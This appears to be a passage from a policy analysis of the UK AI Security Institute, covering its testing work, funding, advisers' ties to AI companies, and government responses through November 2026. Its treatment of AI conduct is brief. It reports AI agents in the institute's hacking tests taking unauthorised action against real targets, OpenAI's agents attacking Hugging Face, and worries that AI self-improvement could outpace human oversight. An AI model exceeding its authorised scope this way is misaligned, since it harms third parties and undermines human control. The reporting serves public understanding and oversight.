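The institute had worked on cyberattacks from the start, and this work grew quickly. By May 2025 it had more than 80 automated tests. It also used "expert probing", in which specialists in hacking and AI worked together on a model to find the limit of what it could do. At that time its researchers planned to test agents on simulated company networks, and by 2026 they were doing so. The New York Times reported in May 2026 that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete a 32-step attack on such a network much faster than a skilled person, who would usually need 20 hours.

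Work on weapons is hard to compare because much of it is secret. In its research agenda, the institute declined to describe its work on dual-use science in any detail. The only two posts labelled as chemistry and biology date from 26 October 2026. The institute does release summaries of results. In December 2025 it reported that models had far surpassed PhD-level experts in some parts of chemistry and biology, according to MLex's *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says* (2025).

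The criminal misuse team began by testing how readily models would help criminals. It worked with other government bodies to write questions about crime, some openly harmful and some with possible innocent uses. One was how to embezzle money from a company without the auditors noticing. The team put reworded versions of the questions to a range of models, and another model graded each answer as substantial help, insubstantial help or a refusal. Team members acknowledged that the tests covered only text and single questions, whereas a real fraudster would keep asking.

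Crime took up much of the Munich announcement, but only three of the 72 later posts are mainly about it: one on future crimes, one on child sexual abuse material, and one on fraud and cybercrime. The institute has written publicly about loss of control six times as often, though the Home Office has no doubt seen more of its work on crime than the public has.

Kyle's order to test models wherever they came from had clearer results. In 2026 the institute assessed leading "open" models, which anyone can download and alter, including China's DeepSeek V4-Pro. It estimated that they were four to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking, compared with six to ten months during most of 2025. The institute and its American counterpart also assessed Kimi K3, another Chinese model. The institute had tested publicly available models before, but here staff seem to have been doing what a minister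 had just asked for, as the politics account predicts.

Some critics expected the institute to become more military. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025) took the partnership with the Ministry of Defence's laboratory as a sign that the government was turning towards the use of frontier AI in defence. Kyle told Onwurah that the partners were assessing what advanced models could do in sensitive areas of science. The institute was already studying such dangers before it was renamed, and no published work shows it helping the armed forces to use AI. The recasting account is right that the renaming brought more work on crime and closer ties to defence, but in the published record these were added to the older work rather than replacing it.

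### Bias and effects on people

In 2023 the government had said the new institute would explore all the risks of AI, including social harms, and eWeek called the narrower remit a significant departure from that. This is a fair description of the change from the government's promises, but there is less evidence that the institute's work changed. None of the 25 posts from before the renaming is about bias, and the first published tests, in spring 2024, covered cyber, chemical and biological risks, safeguards and autonomous systems. The demonstration of class bias that Matt Clifford described to MPs after Bletchley seems to have had no published follow-up. If the institute ever had a programme on bias, it had disappeared from public view while the Conservatives were in office.

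The institute's research on unfair treatment did not fall steeply after the election, because there was almost none left to cut. The renaming ended the possibility that the institute would take the subject up again. On this subject, the recasting account is right about the institute's remit but wrong, or at least unsupported, about its research.

The institute did more research on other social effects. Its researchers studied how chatbots change political opinions and published the results in *Science* in December 2025. They looked at whether chatbots inform or mislead voters, a question close to the free speech arguments that Kyle had ruled out. They also studied how models tend to agree with whatever users tell them, and whether AI systems will say they are AI when asked. In early 2026 they ran a pilot study of productivity with the government's Future of Work Unit.

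Little of this resembles the work of a crime or defence agency. But no title or summary on the blog concerns a system that treats one group of people worse than another.

### Staff, testing and legal powers

The institute had 23 technical researchers in early 2024 and more than 30 that May. Its home page later listed over 100 technical staff, although journalists who visited in 2026 counted roughly 100 employees in all. The date it passed 100 technical staff is not public, so some of the growth could have come before the renaming. According to a New York Times report carried by The Indian Express, staff below the senior leaders could earn up to £145,000, and many had given up multimillion-dollar pay packages at AI companies.

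Staff had evaluated 16 models by the institute's first anniversary in November 2024 and more than 30 by December 2025, so the pace hardly changed. They were probably spending longer on each, since a test in which a model attacks a simulated network takes far more work to set up and assess than a list of questions.

These figures show that Labour kept and enlarged the institute, as both the moderation and politics accounts would predict. Its legal position is more revealing. Ilott and Leung had welcomed a planned legal basis as a "critical step" towards giving the institute "the power and independence" it needed. In June 2025 the law firm Osborne Clarke still expected it to separate from the government and become an arm's-length body (*Government to invest over £2 billion in the UK's AI ecosystem*, 2025). A year later the institute instead moved into the office that serves the prime minister.

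In November 2026 a Commons committee found that the institute still depended on companies' voluntary cooperation, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. The MPs recommended a separate regulator with powers to demand independent checks and halt dangerous training. Ministers had given the institute staff and subjects to study but not power, which favours the political explanation.

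### The money

The published figures for the institute's funding look inconsistent because they cover different periods.

| Announced or reported | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | £100 million | Initial funding, which a DSIT official later described to MPs as two years' money |
| Undated, after staff passed 100 | £66 million | One financial year |
| June 2025 | £240 million | Part of a £2 billion AI settlement for 2026–27 to 2029–30 |
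| May 2026 | £360 million | A reported total, with no breakdown |
| October 2026 | £120 million | Additional money, with no period given in press reports |

GrantForward, a database of research grants, has an older description of the institute that lists £100 million in initial funding and more than 30 technical staff. Spread over two years, that funding comes to £50 million a year. The AI Security Institute later reported funding of £66 million per financial year, about a third more.

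The £240 million came out of the £2 billion that the Spending Review set aside for the Action Plan, as Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported. Wired-GOV's *Spending Review 2025* (2025) gave the four years that the £2 billion covers. Over those years the £240 million averages £60 million a year, slightly less than £66 million even before inflation. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column of September 2026, gives the £240 million and the £66 million side by side, which could suggest that they are separate pots of money. They are not, because the £240 million pays for the annual budget from April 2026.

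The £360 million figure is the least certain. Journalists reported it five months before the government announced the extra £120 million of October 2026, so it is only by coincidence that it equals that sum plus the £240 million. It lies between £340 million, which is the initial £100 million plus the £240 million, and £406 million, which also includes £66 million for 2025–26. It is probably a count of the same money with some years left out or rounded, so adding it to the other figures would probably count money twice.

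The extra £120 million did raise the budget. The Straits Times reported it on 24 October in *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, and the chancellor, John Healey, confirmed it in the Budget four days later. If it covers the last three years of the settlement, it would add £40 million a year to the £60 million. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) listed it beside £165 million for work on biological threats, £40 million for a unit to investigate AI agents that go wrong, and £140 million more for British AI companies through the Sovereign AI Unit.

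In 2023 the Conservatives promised to hold the institute's funding steady until the end of the decade. At £50 million a year, that would have come to £200 million over the four years of Labour's settlement. Labour gave £240 million, so in protecting the institute it was in large part keeping Sunak's promise. It could have dropped that promise, just as it had cancelled the Edinburgh supercomputer, another of Sunak's projects. The institute's share of the £2 billion was 12 per cent, less than half of what the Sovereign AI Unit could receive.

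The settlement of 2025 therefore gives the moderation account modest support. Its place in the Action Plan budget fits the recasting account, because it made safety research part of a programme for growth. The October money fits the politics account best, because it followed a change of prime minister and several months of alarming incidents, while the staff had been in place for years without a rise on that scale.

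### The international network drops "safety"

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes also changed its name. Ten members, including the United States, Japan and the European Union, had launched it in San Francisco in November 2024. In their mission statement, they described themselves as technical organisations that aimed to advance AI safety, help governments and society understand the risks, and suggest solutions (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024).

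Members reportedly elected Ilott as chair at the Vancouver meeting in July 2025. They also argued about the name. According to THE AI, the Americans wanted to replace "safety" with "standards" and the British wanted "security", the words in their own institutes' new names. Japan, Singapore and South Korea objected, and the members put off the decision until December.

Ilott was due to begin as chair in November, but by then he had left the institute for DSIT. The only source for his election is THE AI, a trade publication that gives the wrong month for the Paris summit. When the government announced the results of the December meeting in San Diego, it said that Britain would be "Network Coordinator" and quoted Beaumont and the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. It did not mention Ilott or a chair, so he may never have served.

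The members chose the name International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which left out safety, security and standards. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* explained the change as a response to the pace of AI development and to long-term priorities. Hersey and Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name*, reported it as another official title to drop the word "safety".

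The members' joint work had largely fitted the new name for some time. In July 2025, before the renaming, they published a joint test of AI agents covering leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyber threats. In July 2026 they met in Seoul and produced guidance on good practice in evaluation, which the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* presented as a way to build trust and adoption. Suggesting solutions has become a less prominent aim, but testing together and agreeing on methods were their main work both before and after the renaming.

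The argument in Vancouver is good, if awkward, evidence for the recasting account. It is the only documented time that Britain, while a summit-era official directed its institute, asked other countries to remove "safety" from a shared name. The request matched government policy, and a civil servant could hardly have argued for the opposite. Britain also got only half of what it wanted, since the name dropped "safety" but did not add "security".

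## Company ties of the advisers

Ministers brought in several of the summit-era advisers for their knowledge of the technology industry, but their ties to it have made people suspicious of their advice. An adviser can have a personal stake in a policy through current holdings or income, or through a job he hopes to get later. The British government has separate rules for current interests and later jobs, and only the first clearly applied to Matt Clifford, who wrote the Action Plan.

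### What Clifford owned while he advised

Clifford was chief executive of Entrepreneur First and chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) throughout his work on the plan. According to DSIT's published register, he also had about 40 direct investments, four more through a partnership, and stakes in six private funds. Several were in fields the plan set out to help. They included Helsing, which makes AI software for armed forces, the San Francisco Compute Company, which sells time on AI chips, and Code First Girls, a technical education provider he co-founded. He declared no direct stake in Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

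DSIT first published these interests on 10 October 2024, five weeks after his formal appointment as lead reviewer ended.

The safeguards in the register date from January 2025, when he became Starmer's AI Opportunities Adviser. He could not make new investments in companies that develop or deploy AI, build safety tools, teach digital skills, or provide computing power and other digital infrastructure, and he needed permission from DSIT's permanent secretary to change the size of his existing ones. He had to stay out of Entrepreneur First's investment decisions during the appointment and for ten weeks afterwards, and the firm could not invest in AI companies that he had coached or advised since his appointment. He also had to withdraw from any public procurement decision.

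He had to sell only one holding, his shares in Faculty, a British AI company that works for government departments. He could not sell them for more than they were worth on the day he signed the agreement, so he could not profit from any rise in value while in office. He had sold the shares by 24 February 2025, so he owned them while writing the plan. The register lists no comparable conditions for the review itself, although his appointment letter may have contained some.

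The government had been stricter with Ian Hogarth in 2023, though over a narrower range of investments, since he agreed to give up his holdings in foundation-model and AI safety companies. Selling shares removes the motive to favour a company. Freezing them, as Clifford did with most of his investments, prevents an adviser from trading on what he learns in government, but he still gains if his policies raise their value.

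Less is public about the investments of Jade Leung and Henry de Zoete because they worked in government as civil servants, and departments publish much less about officials' shareholdings than about those of ministerial appointees. Leung left OpenAI in 2023, and it would matter a good deal if she kept shares in the company. De Zoete's background as a technology entrepreneur became more relevant in March 2026, when DSIT hired him as an investment adviser.

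### The agreement with Anthropic

On 14 February 2025, the day that Peter Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute, DSIT signed a memorandum of understanding with Anthropic. The best summaries of it are in letters from the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA), which until October 2025 vetted the jobs that ministers and senior officials took after leaving government. ACOBA's *Advice Letter* (2025) to Rishi Sunak describes a non-binding partnership with five parts:

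- using Anthropic's Claude model to improve how people find government information and use services online
- working out good practice for advanced AI in the public sector
- research with the institute on what models can do and the security risks they create
- using Anthropic's data on how people use AI to study its effects on jobs
- supporting British start-ups and universities with Anthropic's tools

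When ACOBA was considering a job for Sunak's former chief of staff, Liam Booth-Smith, the Cabinet Office told the committee that DSIT had signed the agreement on behalf of all departments in order to deploy Claude within them. The agreement was non-binding, but on this description the government was already a likely customer of a company whose models the institute tested.

DSIT signed a similar agreement with OpenAI in July 2025 and another with Google DeepMind that December. ACOBA's letters name DSIT as the lead on the Anthropic agreement but do not name the people who negotiated it. No public evidence shows that Clifford was involved, though he is an obvious candidate because his January 2025 notice gave him an ambassadorial role with leading AI companies. He had left government by the time DSIT signed the Google DeepMind agreement, so the policy did not depend on him.

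### Three jobs at one company

Booth-Smith went to Anthropic first. According to ACOBA's *Advice Letter* (2025) on his case, he applied for an advertised, full-time post in external affairs. His only contact with the company while in office was in May 2023, when he attended Sunak's meeting with the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic as an observer. The committee let him take the job on condition that for two years after leaving Downing Street he did not lobby the British government or approach it on Anthropic's behalf. For the same period he could not lobby contacts he had made in other governments while in office to win business for the company. Anthropic had hired someone else to deal with British officials.

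Sunak became a senior adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft in the autumn of 2025, as SiliconANGLE's *Former UK Prime Minister Rishi Sunak joins Microsoft and Anthropic* (2025) reported. He told ACOBA that his part-time role at Anthropic would be like working in an internal think tank, and that he would give his pay to a charity he had set up with his wife. The committee found that he had made no decision specific to Anthropic and did not think the job could reasonably be seen as a reward, but noted that he had introduced policies that might have benefited such a company. He could not initiate any contact with the government or lobby it for Anthropic until July 2026.

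Sunak also argued that what he had known in office was out of date, citing Labour's new policies, including the Action Plan and the institute's new name. The committee agreed that time and political change had reduced the risk. But the plan's author had been Sunak's representative at Bletchley, and officials appointed under Sunak were still running the institute when it changed its name. The ban on contact mattered because, although his knowledge of particular decisions was no doubt out of date, he still knew many of the people who would make the next ones.

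Of the three, Clifford had the most senior job dealing with governments. On 2 September 2026 Anthropic announced him as managing director of international affairs, in charge of its work with governments outside North America. The company told The Stack that he would report to its chief global affairs officer, Tino Cuéllar, and join a 70-person policy and global affairs team (*UK's ARIA chair and former AI tsar joins Anthropic*). Clifford wrote that no single actor should make the decisions that will shape AI's impact, and that Anthropic took seriously people's wish for a say in them.

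Matt Clifford planned to remain chair of ARIA, which spends public money on research, much of it involving AI, while taking a post at Anthropic. Two days later Chi Onwurah, the chair of the Commons technology committee, objected in a letter to Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, published as the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). She called the combination "a clear conflict of interest" and described the Anthropic post as global lobbying. Anthropic had said that the two jobs would not conflict, according to Figueiredo's *UK research agency chair to step down amid concerns over Anthropic role* (2026). On 7 September Clifford announced that he would leave ARIA so that his new job would not distract from its work. Stan's *Matt Clifford quits ARIA* (2026) notes that the Guardian reported that senior MPs had forced him out, while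 Clifford presented the decision as his own.

The science minister, Chris McDonald (2026), gave Onwurah the government's account on 18 September. Officials had learned of Clifford's plans on 31 July and agreed safeguards with him in August. He would stand aside from decisions that could benefit Anthropic, and could not use ARIA's information to the company's advantage. After Clifford resigned, McDonald let him stay until 6 November while the department looked for a successor, but on tighter terms. During that time, ARIA could not form any partnership with Anthropic and had to report to the department every fortnight.

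Onwurah had also asked whether any conflict would be too serious to manage by standing aside. McDonald did not answer directly, but wrote that he had confidence in the safeguards and had asked officials to look for ways to strengthen his department's handling of conflicts. Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026) reported Onwurah's view that "questions remain".

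The August 2026 assessment covered only whether Clifford could remain chair of ARIA, not whether someone who had advised the prime minister on AI until July 2025 should represent an AI company to governments 13 months later.

### Why the rules on later jobs missed him

The *Business Appointment Rules for Crown Servants*, updated on 13 October 2025, may require civil servants to get permission before leaving for an outside job. The rules cover permanent officials, people on fixed-term contracts or secondment, and special advisers. They apply for two years after someone leaves a senior post and usually for one year after a more junior one. The strictest terms are for directors general and permanent secretaries, who must seek permission for every new job and normally cannot lobby the government for two years. These terms also cover temporary promotions, so they applied to Ollie Ilott when he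 became interim director general in 2025. The *Business Appointment Rules for ministers* require former ministers to seek advice for two years.

Ministers closed ACOBA on the day of that update. The Civil Service Commission took over cases involving the most senior officials and special advisers, and the prime minister's independent adviser on ministerial standards took over cases involving former ministers. Civil Service World's *Reforms alone not enough, warns final Acoba chair* reported that ACOBA's last interim chair, Isabel Doverty, welcomed the reform but warned the Cabinet Office that restructuring would not be enough.

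Clifford was a "ministerial direct appointee", someone a minister picks for a short, defined task without needing an open competition. Such appointees are not civil servants. The Cabinet Office's *Guidance on Making Direct Ministerial Appointments* (2026) lists what their appointment letters must cover. The list includes conflicts of interest, confidentiality and termination, but not later employment. The October 2025 version, by the department's Propriety and Ethics Team, has the same list. The two-year period for senior officials also runs from the last day of *paid* civil service employment, and Clifford was unpaid as Starmer's adviser. He therefore appears to have fallen outside the rules on later jobs, except for any duties in his own appointment letter.

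| Person | Left the government role | Job at Anthropic | Limits on contact with the British government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liam Booth-Smith | July 2024 | External affairs, from mid-2025 | No lobbying or approaches until July 2026 |
| Rishi Sunak | July 2024 | Senior adviser, from autumn 2025 | No lobbying or approaches until July 2026 |
| Matt Clifford | July 2025 | Managing director of international affairs, from September 2026 | Apparently none arising from his work as adviser |

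If Clifford had been a senior civil servant with the same duties, he would almost certainly have needed permission. Civil servants must apply if they had official dealings with the future employer in their last two years of service, or if the new job involves lobbying the government. The gap is odd because he had more to do with AI policy in 2025 than Booth-Smith had in 2023.

### Telling interested advice from honest advice

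Clifford's Action Plan recommended public money for British AI companies, far more computing power, help for founders, and regulators who made room for new products. These recommendations suited his own investments, but someone who had spent his career helping people to start technology companies, and had invested his own money on the same beliefs, would also have recommended them honestly. The match between his advice and his interests therefore does not show that the interests produced the advice.

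His evidence to MPs in November 2023 shows that he had not adopted his concern for small firms to suit Labour. But he was already running Entrepreneur First, so his consistency does not clear him of bias towards start-ups. The evidence does count against the idea that he formed his views with a job at Anthropic in mind, since he expressed them almost three years before he took it.

The plan also contains advice that a large American developer might have disliked. Clifford asked ministers to clarify the rules for frontier models quickly, and he proposed a state unit to invest in British companies that could compete at the frontier. On openDemocracy, Tom Darling complained that British start-ups would now be competing against the man who was supposed to be their champion. That is a fair complaint about Clifford's 2026 job, but it makes it harder to argue that he wrote the plan for Anthropic's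 benefit. Still, these recommendations are weaker evidence of independence than they look, because Anthropic's chief executive was also calling for more urgency about the dangers of AI in February 2025, and Clifford also asked ministers in the plan to protect the institute's working relationships, which depended on the companies' goodwill.

The date when Clifford and Anthropic first discussed a job is not public. If they discussed it while he was Starmer's adviser, the case against him would be serious, but the hope of a job could hardly have influenced the plan if the discussions began in 2026. Records of his contacts with Anthropic as adviser, which are also not public, would help in assessing the case, as would a comparison of the companies in his register with those that received money or contracts under the plan.

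Leung can be judged partly on her team's work, because it published results about her former employer. If she had favoured OpenAI, the institute would probably have gone easy on its models, but it reported serious safety gaps in every leading model it had tested. Outsiders cannot see what it chose not to publish, and it had a reason to be tactful, because it could test new models only if the companies let it. But a chief technology officer who had never worked in industry would have had the same reason. The institute's dependence on the companies is a more serious problem than anyone's past employment, and a law giving it the right to test models would reduce that dependence more than stricter rules on shareholdings would.

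These doubts matter most to the recasting account. If Clifford's interests influenced the plan, his backing gave it less authority than ministers claimed. But Kyle had set growth as the purpose before Clifford started, so any bias would mostly have affected which companies benefited and how.

### The case for hiring from industry

When the taskforce began, almost no one at DSIT had experience of frontier AI research. The people who knew how companies trained the largest models, and what could go wrong, worked for those companies or had recently left them. If the government had refused to hire them, it would have had to take the companies' word about their own products. This is a strong argument for recruiting someone like Leung, who left OpenAI and took a government salary.

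Direct appointments are meant to bring in the same kind of expertise for a short time. The Cabinet Office expects them usually to be unpaid and to last less than 18 months, and appointees cannot exercise executive authority. Unpaid appointees must earn a living elsewhere, so some conflict of interest is inherent in the arrangement. Ministers could have asked Clifford to sell his Faculty shares before the review rather than after it, but they could not have expected him to give up Entrepreneur First.

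The same reasoning applies to later jobs. The official rules start from the principle that it is in the public interest for people to move between government and other work, and an unpaid adviser would be unlikely to accept a two-year ban on working in his own industry. But Booth-Smith's conditions did not stop him from joining Anthropic. They required the company to use somebody else to ask the British government for anything, or to seek business from foreign contacts he had made in office. On the same terms, Clifford could have taken his job in September 2026, but colleagues would have had to handle Anthropic's requests to the British government until July 2027. He also could not have sought business for Anthropic from foreign officials he had met through his government work, which might have mattered because he had dealt with so many of them before the Bletchley summit.

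## The same people under a new prime minister in 2026

Andy Burnham kept most of Keir Starmer's AI team when he became prime minister in July 2026, including the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, and the officials who had worked on the Bletchley summit. Policy should have changed little if those officials had been steering it, and quickly if prime ministers were. The government put growth first for about two months, and then Burnham turned towards safety and went further, at least in words, than Labour had gone since the election.

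### July: a taskforce for growth

Burnham closed DSIT and moved its AI work to the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet (OPMC), which brought together Downing Street and the core of the Cabinet Office. On 24 July the Cabinet Office announced that the new AI Taskforce in the OPMC would direct and carry out the government's AI strategy and lead the adoption of AI across the public sector. Burnham hoped for "good growth in every postcode". The announcement does not contain the words "safety" or "risk", and its only sentence about the AI Security Institute (AISI), near the end, is about moving responsibility for it to the new office. On the same day Patrick Vallance, the taskforce's chair, also became chair of the Oxford–Cambridge Growth Corridor, a plan to develop the region between the two cities.

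Burnham began roughly where Starmer had left off, with a remit that would have fitted easily into Matt Clifford's Action Plan. The institute's move may have mattered more than the announcement suggested, because its director no longer had a separate department between him and the prime minister's staff. It is hard to say how much this added, since Leung had already reported directly to Starmer for almost a year while she was the institute's chief technology officer.

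### August and September: incidents and a dispute over access

On 28 July, security staff at the AI Security Institute noticed unusual transfers of data out of its research systems. According to the institute's *Incident Report*, published a week later, testers had set AI agents a hacking challenge with open internet access and some safety filters switched off. They ran it 122 times with several models, and in 10 of those runs an agent took unauthorised action against real targets. Staff contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

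In July, OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In early September Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons technology committee, asked Narayan whether companies' voluntary commitments were still enough after that attack, or whether he was considering new legal requirements. She asked this in the letter, published by UK Parliament, in which she objected to Clifford's new job at Anthropic. On 7 September the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to de Zoete that it had asked to see the institute almost two months earlier and had its request confirmed only that week. The institute had changed its director and its department in the meantime, which may explain the delay.

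The dispute over access to models became public at about the same time. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, and on 9 September Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, asked Burnham about it in the Commons. Burnham replied, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*, that AI posed risks to national security but could also help keep the country safe. The Cabinet Office's statement did not deny the report. It described close work with the industry, including Anthropic, and cited the institute's testing of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release the previous week. That autumn the White House reportedly asked both companies to keep new models from British testers, and Narayan spent weeks negotiating.

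This was a hard test of the idea that companies cooperated because they trusted the institute's staff. Leung, who had worked at OpenAI, was still chief technology officer, de Zoete was director, and Anthropic had just hired Clifford. Yet OpenAI supplied its model and Anthropic, if the report was right, did not. If Washington had asked for the delay, officials in London could have done little about it, and a minister had to negotiate.

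In November, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, attributed the trouble to the institute's lack of legal power over the companies. They admired the institute and credited it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release, but thought its way of working had come under threat.

Burnham's emphasis had already begun to change. On 22 September he told the UN General Assembly that Britain would work towards principles and standards for developing the most capable AI systems securely and with appropriate transparency.

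### October: standards and money

On 12 October the AI Security Institute explained its part in carrying out the promise Burnham had made at the UN. Its staff wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks were now emerging earlier, while companies were still developing their models. Testing a finished model just before release, which had been the institute's best-known work, comes too late to catch such risks. The staff wanted to help developers agree on good practice that might later inform formal technical standards, but said the institute was "not seeking to mandate requirements".

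The institute's extra £120 million in the October Budget was presumably part of a package that 10 Downing Street later put at £500 million. If so, most of the rest went to cyber defences that use AI and to protecting schools, hospitals and councils. Just before the Budget, Taylor (2026) wrote in *The UK's AI Security Institute* that the institute kept Britain in touch with American and Chinese progress but was treading "a delicate path" as calls for regulation grew louder.

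### The institute's letter

De Zoete and Burnikell dated their four-page letter to Burnham 29 November, and his office published it the next afternoon. Their main conclusion, which Burnham read out to MPs, was that on the current course AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though they remained "highly uncertain" about this. They were concerned about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without human involvement. According to The Straits Times, they thought companies' growing use of AI to build new models had brought this "a lot closer in recent months".

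The business news site Inc. Russia summarised their evidence, much of which came from the companies:

- In August, Anthropic's Claude models did most of the work in 26 per cent of the company's research tasks, under human supervision. In February the figure had been below 1 per cent.
- AI played a substantial part in more than 90 per cent of Anthropic's research work, although the company had not yet seen a fully autonomous process for developing a new model.
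- The average OpenAI researcher managed agents that did nearly six eight-hour days of work every day, compared with about half a day's work at the start of the year.
- In September the agents' work, at the rates OpenAI charges for access to its models, would have cost about twice the researchers' pay, not counting shares.

De Zoete and Burnikell argued that AI could speed up its own development considerably as early as 2027, even without full automation. If AI systems write more code and run more experiments than people can check, companies will have to hand the checking to other AI systems, and any mistakes those systems miss may affect the next generation of models. Companies also use their strongest models internally for months before release, and may never release some of them, so governments could learn too late what these models can do.

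The two directors said they did not know when progress would speed up or by how much. They said shortages of computing power or new training data could slow it, as could AI systems' difficulty in interpreting ambiguous results, and that many of their figures were the companies' own estimates. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* on the subject, published the same day, added that people still set the research priorities and judged which results to pursue.

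The institute had firmer evidence on hacking. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reported the institute's finding that the length of the cyber tasks AI could complete alone had been doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the doubling time was under five months, and the strongest models since then had improved even faster.

Outside researchers were also studying whether AI was speeding up its own development. In November METR, whose measurements Clifford had cited in his Science Museum talk, published a study of Anthropic based on extensive access to the company. METR concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, a newsletter post by an OpenAI employee, records objections that Anthropic had removed much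 of the data from the public version, and that the company's fast-growing spending on computing power might explain the gains.

De Zoete and Burnikell promised to publish draft voluntary standards within weeks, covering how companies monitor their most advanced models, how open they are about automated research, and how they manage risk. The two men had pointed out that each company decides for itself how much danger to accept, and that outsiders often cannot check whether it keeps to its own limits. Voluntary standards would leave both problems in place unless companies also chose to let inspectors in. The two may have preferred a different remedy, since civil servants can hardly use a public letter to demand a law that ministers have not proposed.

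### Burnham's response

Burnham gave evidence that day to the Liaison Committee, which brings together the chairs of the Commons select committees. He warned that the world was approaching a tipping point, though he also said it was not "all doom". He wanted countries to agree on four guardrails, which Downing Street set out in full:

1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
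2. Developers are open with governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
4. The public can be confident that AI does good, for example in science and medicine, and that bad actors cannot get hold of it.

Britain was due to lead the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and Burnham wanted its members to adopt a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* dated the Manchester summit to 27 and 28 November 2027. Burnham accepted that the world could not wait that long to act. He asked the institute to publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and offered the institute's expertise to other countries. His new AI cabinet committee was responsible for pursuing AI's opportunities as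 well as managing it safely.

Downing Street promised one law in the same announcement, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. It would tighten the rules for essential services such as health and energy, and require them to report serious attacks within 24 hours. The announcement did not include the law on testing frontier models that Labour had been promising in one form or another since 2024. Stuart Harvey, who runs the data company Datactic, told ITPro that Britain should consider making transparency a condition of operating in the country.

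Burnham also took advice from outside the institute. On 28 November, the day before the letter was dated, he spoke to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind about the pace of progress and what governments should do. Amodei had published an essay that month proposing laws that would include risk assessments, audits and independent evaluators, similar to Burnham's second and third guardrails. AP reported that on the day Burnham spoke to MPs, Amodei announced a six-week delay to the next stage of Anthropic's latest model so the company could strengthen its safety.

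### Changes of policy, people and events

The table sets the main changes in policy beside changes of minister and adviser and events outside the government's control.

| Date | Policy | Prime minister and ministers | Summit-era people | Outside events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Labour promises a law on the most powerful models and commissions the Action Plan | Starmer replaces Sunak; Kyle becomes technology secretary | De Zoete leaves; Clifford starts the plan; the institute's leaders stay | |
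| January–February 2025 | Action Plan published; Britain refuses to sign in Paris; the institute becomes the AI Security Institute | No change | Clifford becomes Starmer's adviser | Donald Trump returns to office; JD Vance attacks regulation in Paris |
| June 2025 | £2 billion for AI; frontier AI bill slips by at least a year | No change | Clifford announces his departure | |
| August–November 2025 | No major change | Kendall replaces Kyle; Narayan takes the AI brief | Leung becomes Starmer's adviser; Ilott is promoted to DSIT | |
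| December 2025 | DSIT defends existing regulation | No change | No change | Over 100 parliamentarians ask for stricter rules |
| March–April 2026 | Ministers warn businesses about AI and cyberattacks | No change | De Zoete returns as an investment adviser | Anthropic withholds Mythos from general release |
| July 2026 | DSIT closes; AI Taskforce starts work on growth; the institute moves to OPMC | Burnham replaces Starmer; Narayan attends cabinet | No change until August | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face; agents in the institute's own tests act against real targets |
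| August–September 2026 | Burnham promises work on international standards | No change | Ilott runs the taskforce; de Zoete and Burnikell take senior posts at the institute; Leung gives up two posts | Dispute over access to models; Anthropic researchers warn of human extinction |
| October 2026 | Extra £120 million for the institute | No change | The post of prime minister's AI adviser is empty | |
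| November 2026 | Four guardrails, a proposed Manchester Compact and a cabinet committee | No change | De Zoete and Burnikell write to Burnham | Cyberattack on the work and pensions ministry; METR's study of Anthropic |

Policy changed after the change of prime minister in July 2024, and the machinery of government changed after the next one in July 2026. Policy also changed after outside events in February 2025, when the Paris refusal and the renaming came within four weeks of Trump's return to office, and again in the autumn of 2026. In the table, changes in summit-era staff match changes in policy least closely. The promotions of August 2025 had no visible effect on policy for the rest of that year. The only staff change shortly before a change of direction was the appointment of de Zoete and Burnikell, a few weeks before Burnham's speech to the UN. However, the table records only what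 governments announced, so it would miss anything officials quietly prevented.

In December 2025, during Starmer's last year and before the summer's incidents, the institute published its first report on trends in frontier AI. In the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, Narayan welcomed the report as "evidence, not speculation" that would help unlock AI's benefits for growth and public services. Leung, then Starmer's adviser, also praised it.

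That month the parliamentarians, in a campaign by the pressure group Control AI, asked Starmer for stricter rules on the most powerful systems. City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags* reported DSIT's answer that existing regulation could keep pace. Jonathan Berry, Viscount Camrose, who had been Sunak's AI minister, wanted binding global rules with "tripwires" for very powerful models. Unlike serving officials, he could say so because he was out of office.

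The following April, soon after the institute received Mythos for testing, two of Starmer's ministers wrote to business leaders about hacking. In *AI cyber threats*, Kendall and Jarvis (2026) warned that AI models were becoming able to do work that had needed rare expertise, such as finding weaknesses in computer systems. Starmer's government responded to this new danger by warning companies about their own defences rather than proposing to control the models.

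### Whether events or advisers moved Burnham

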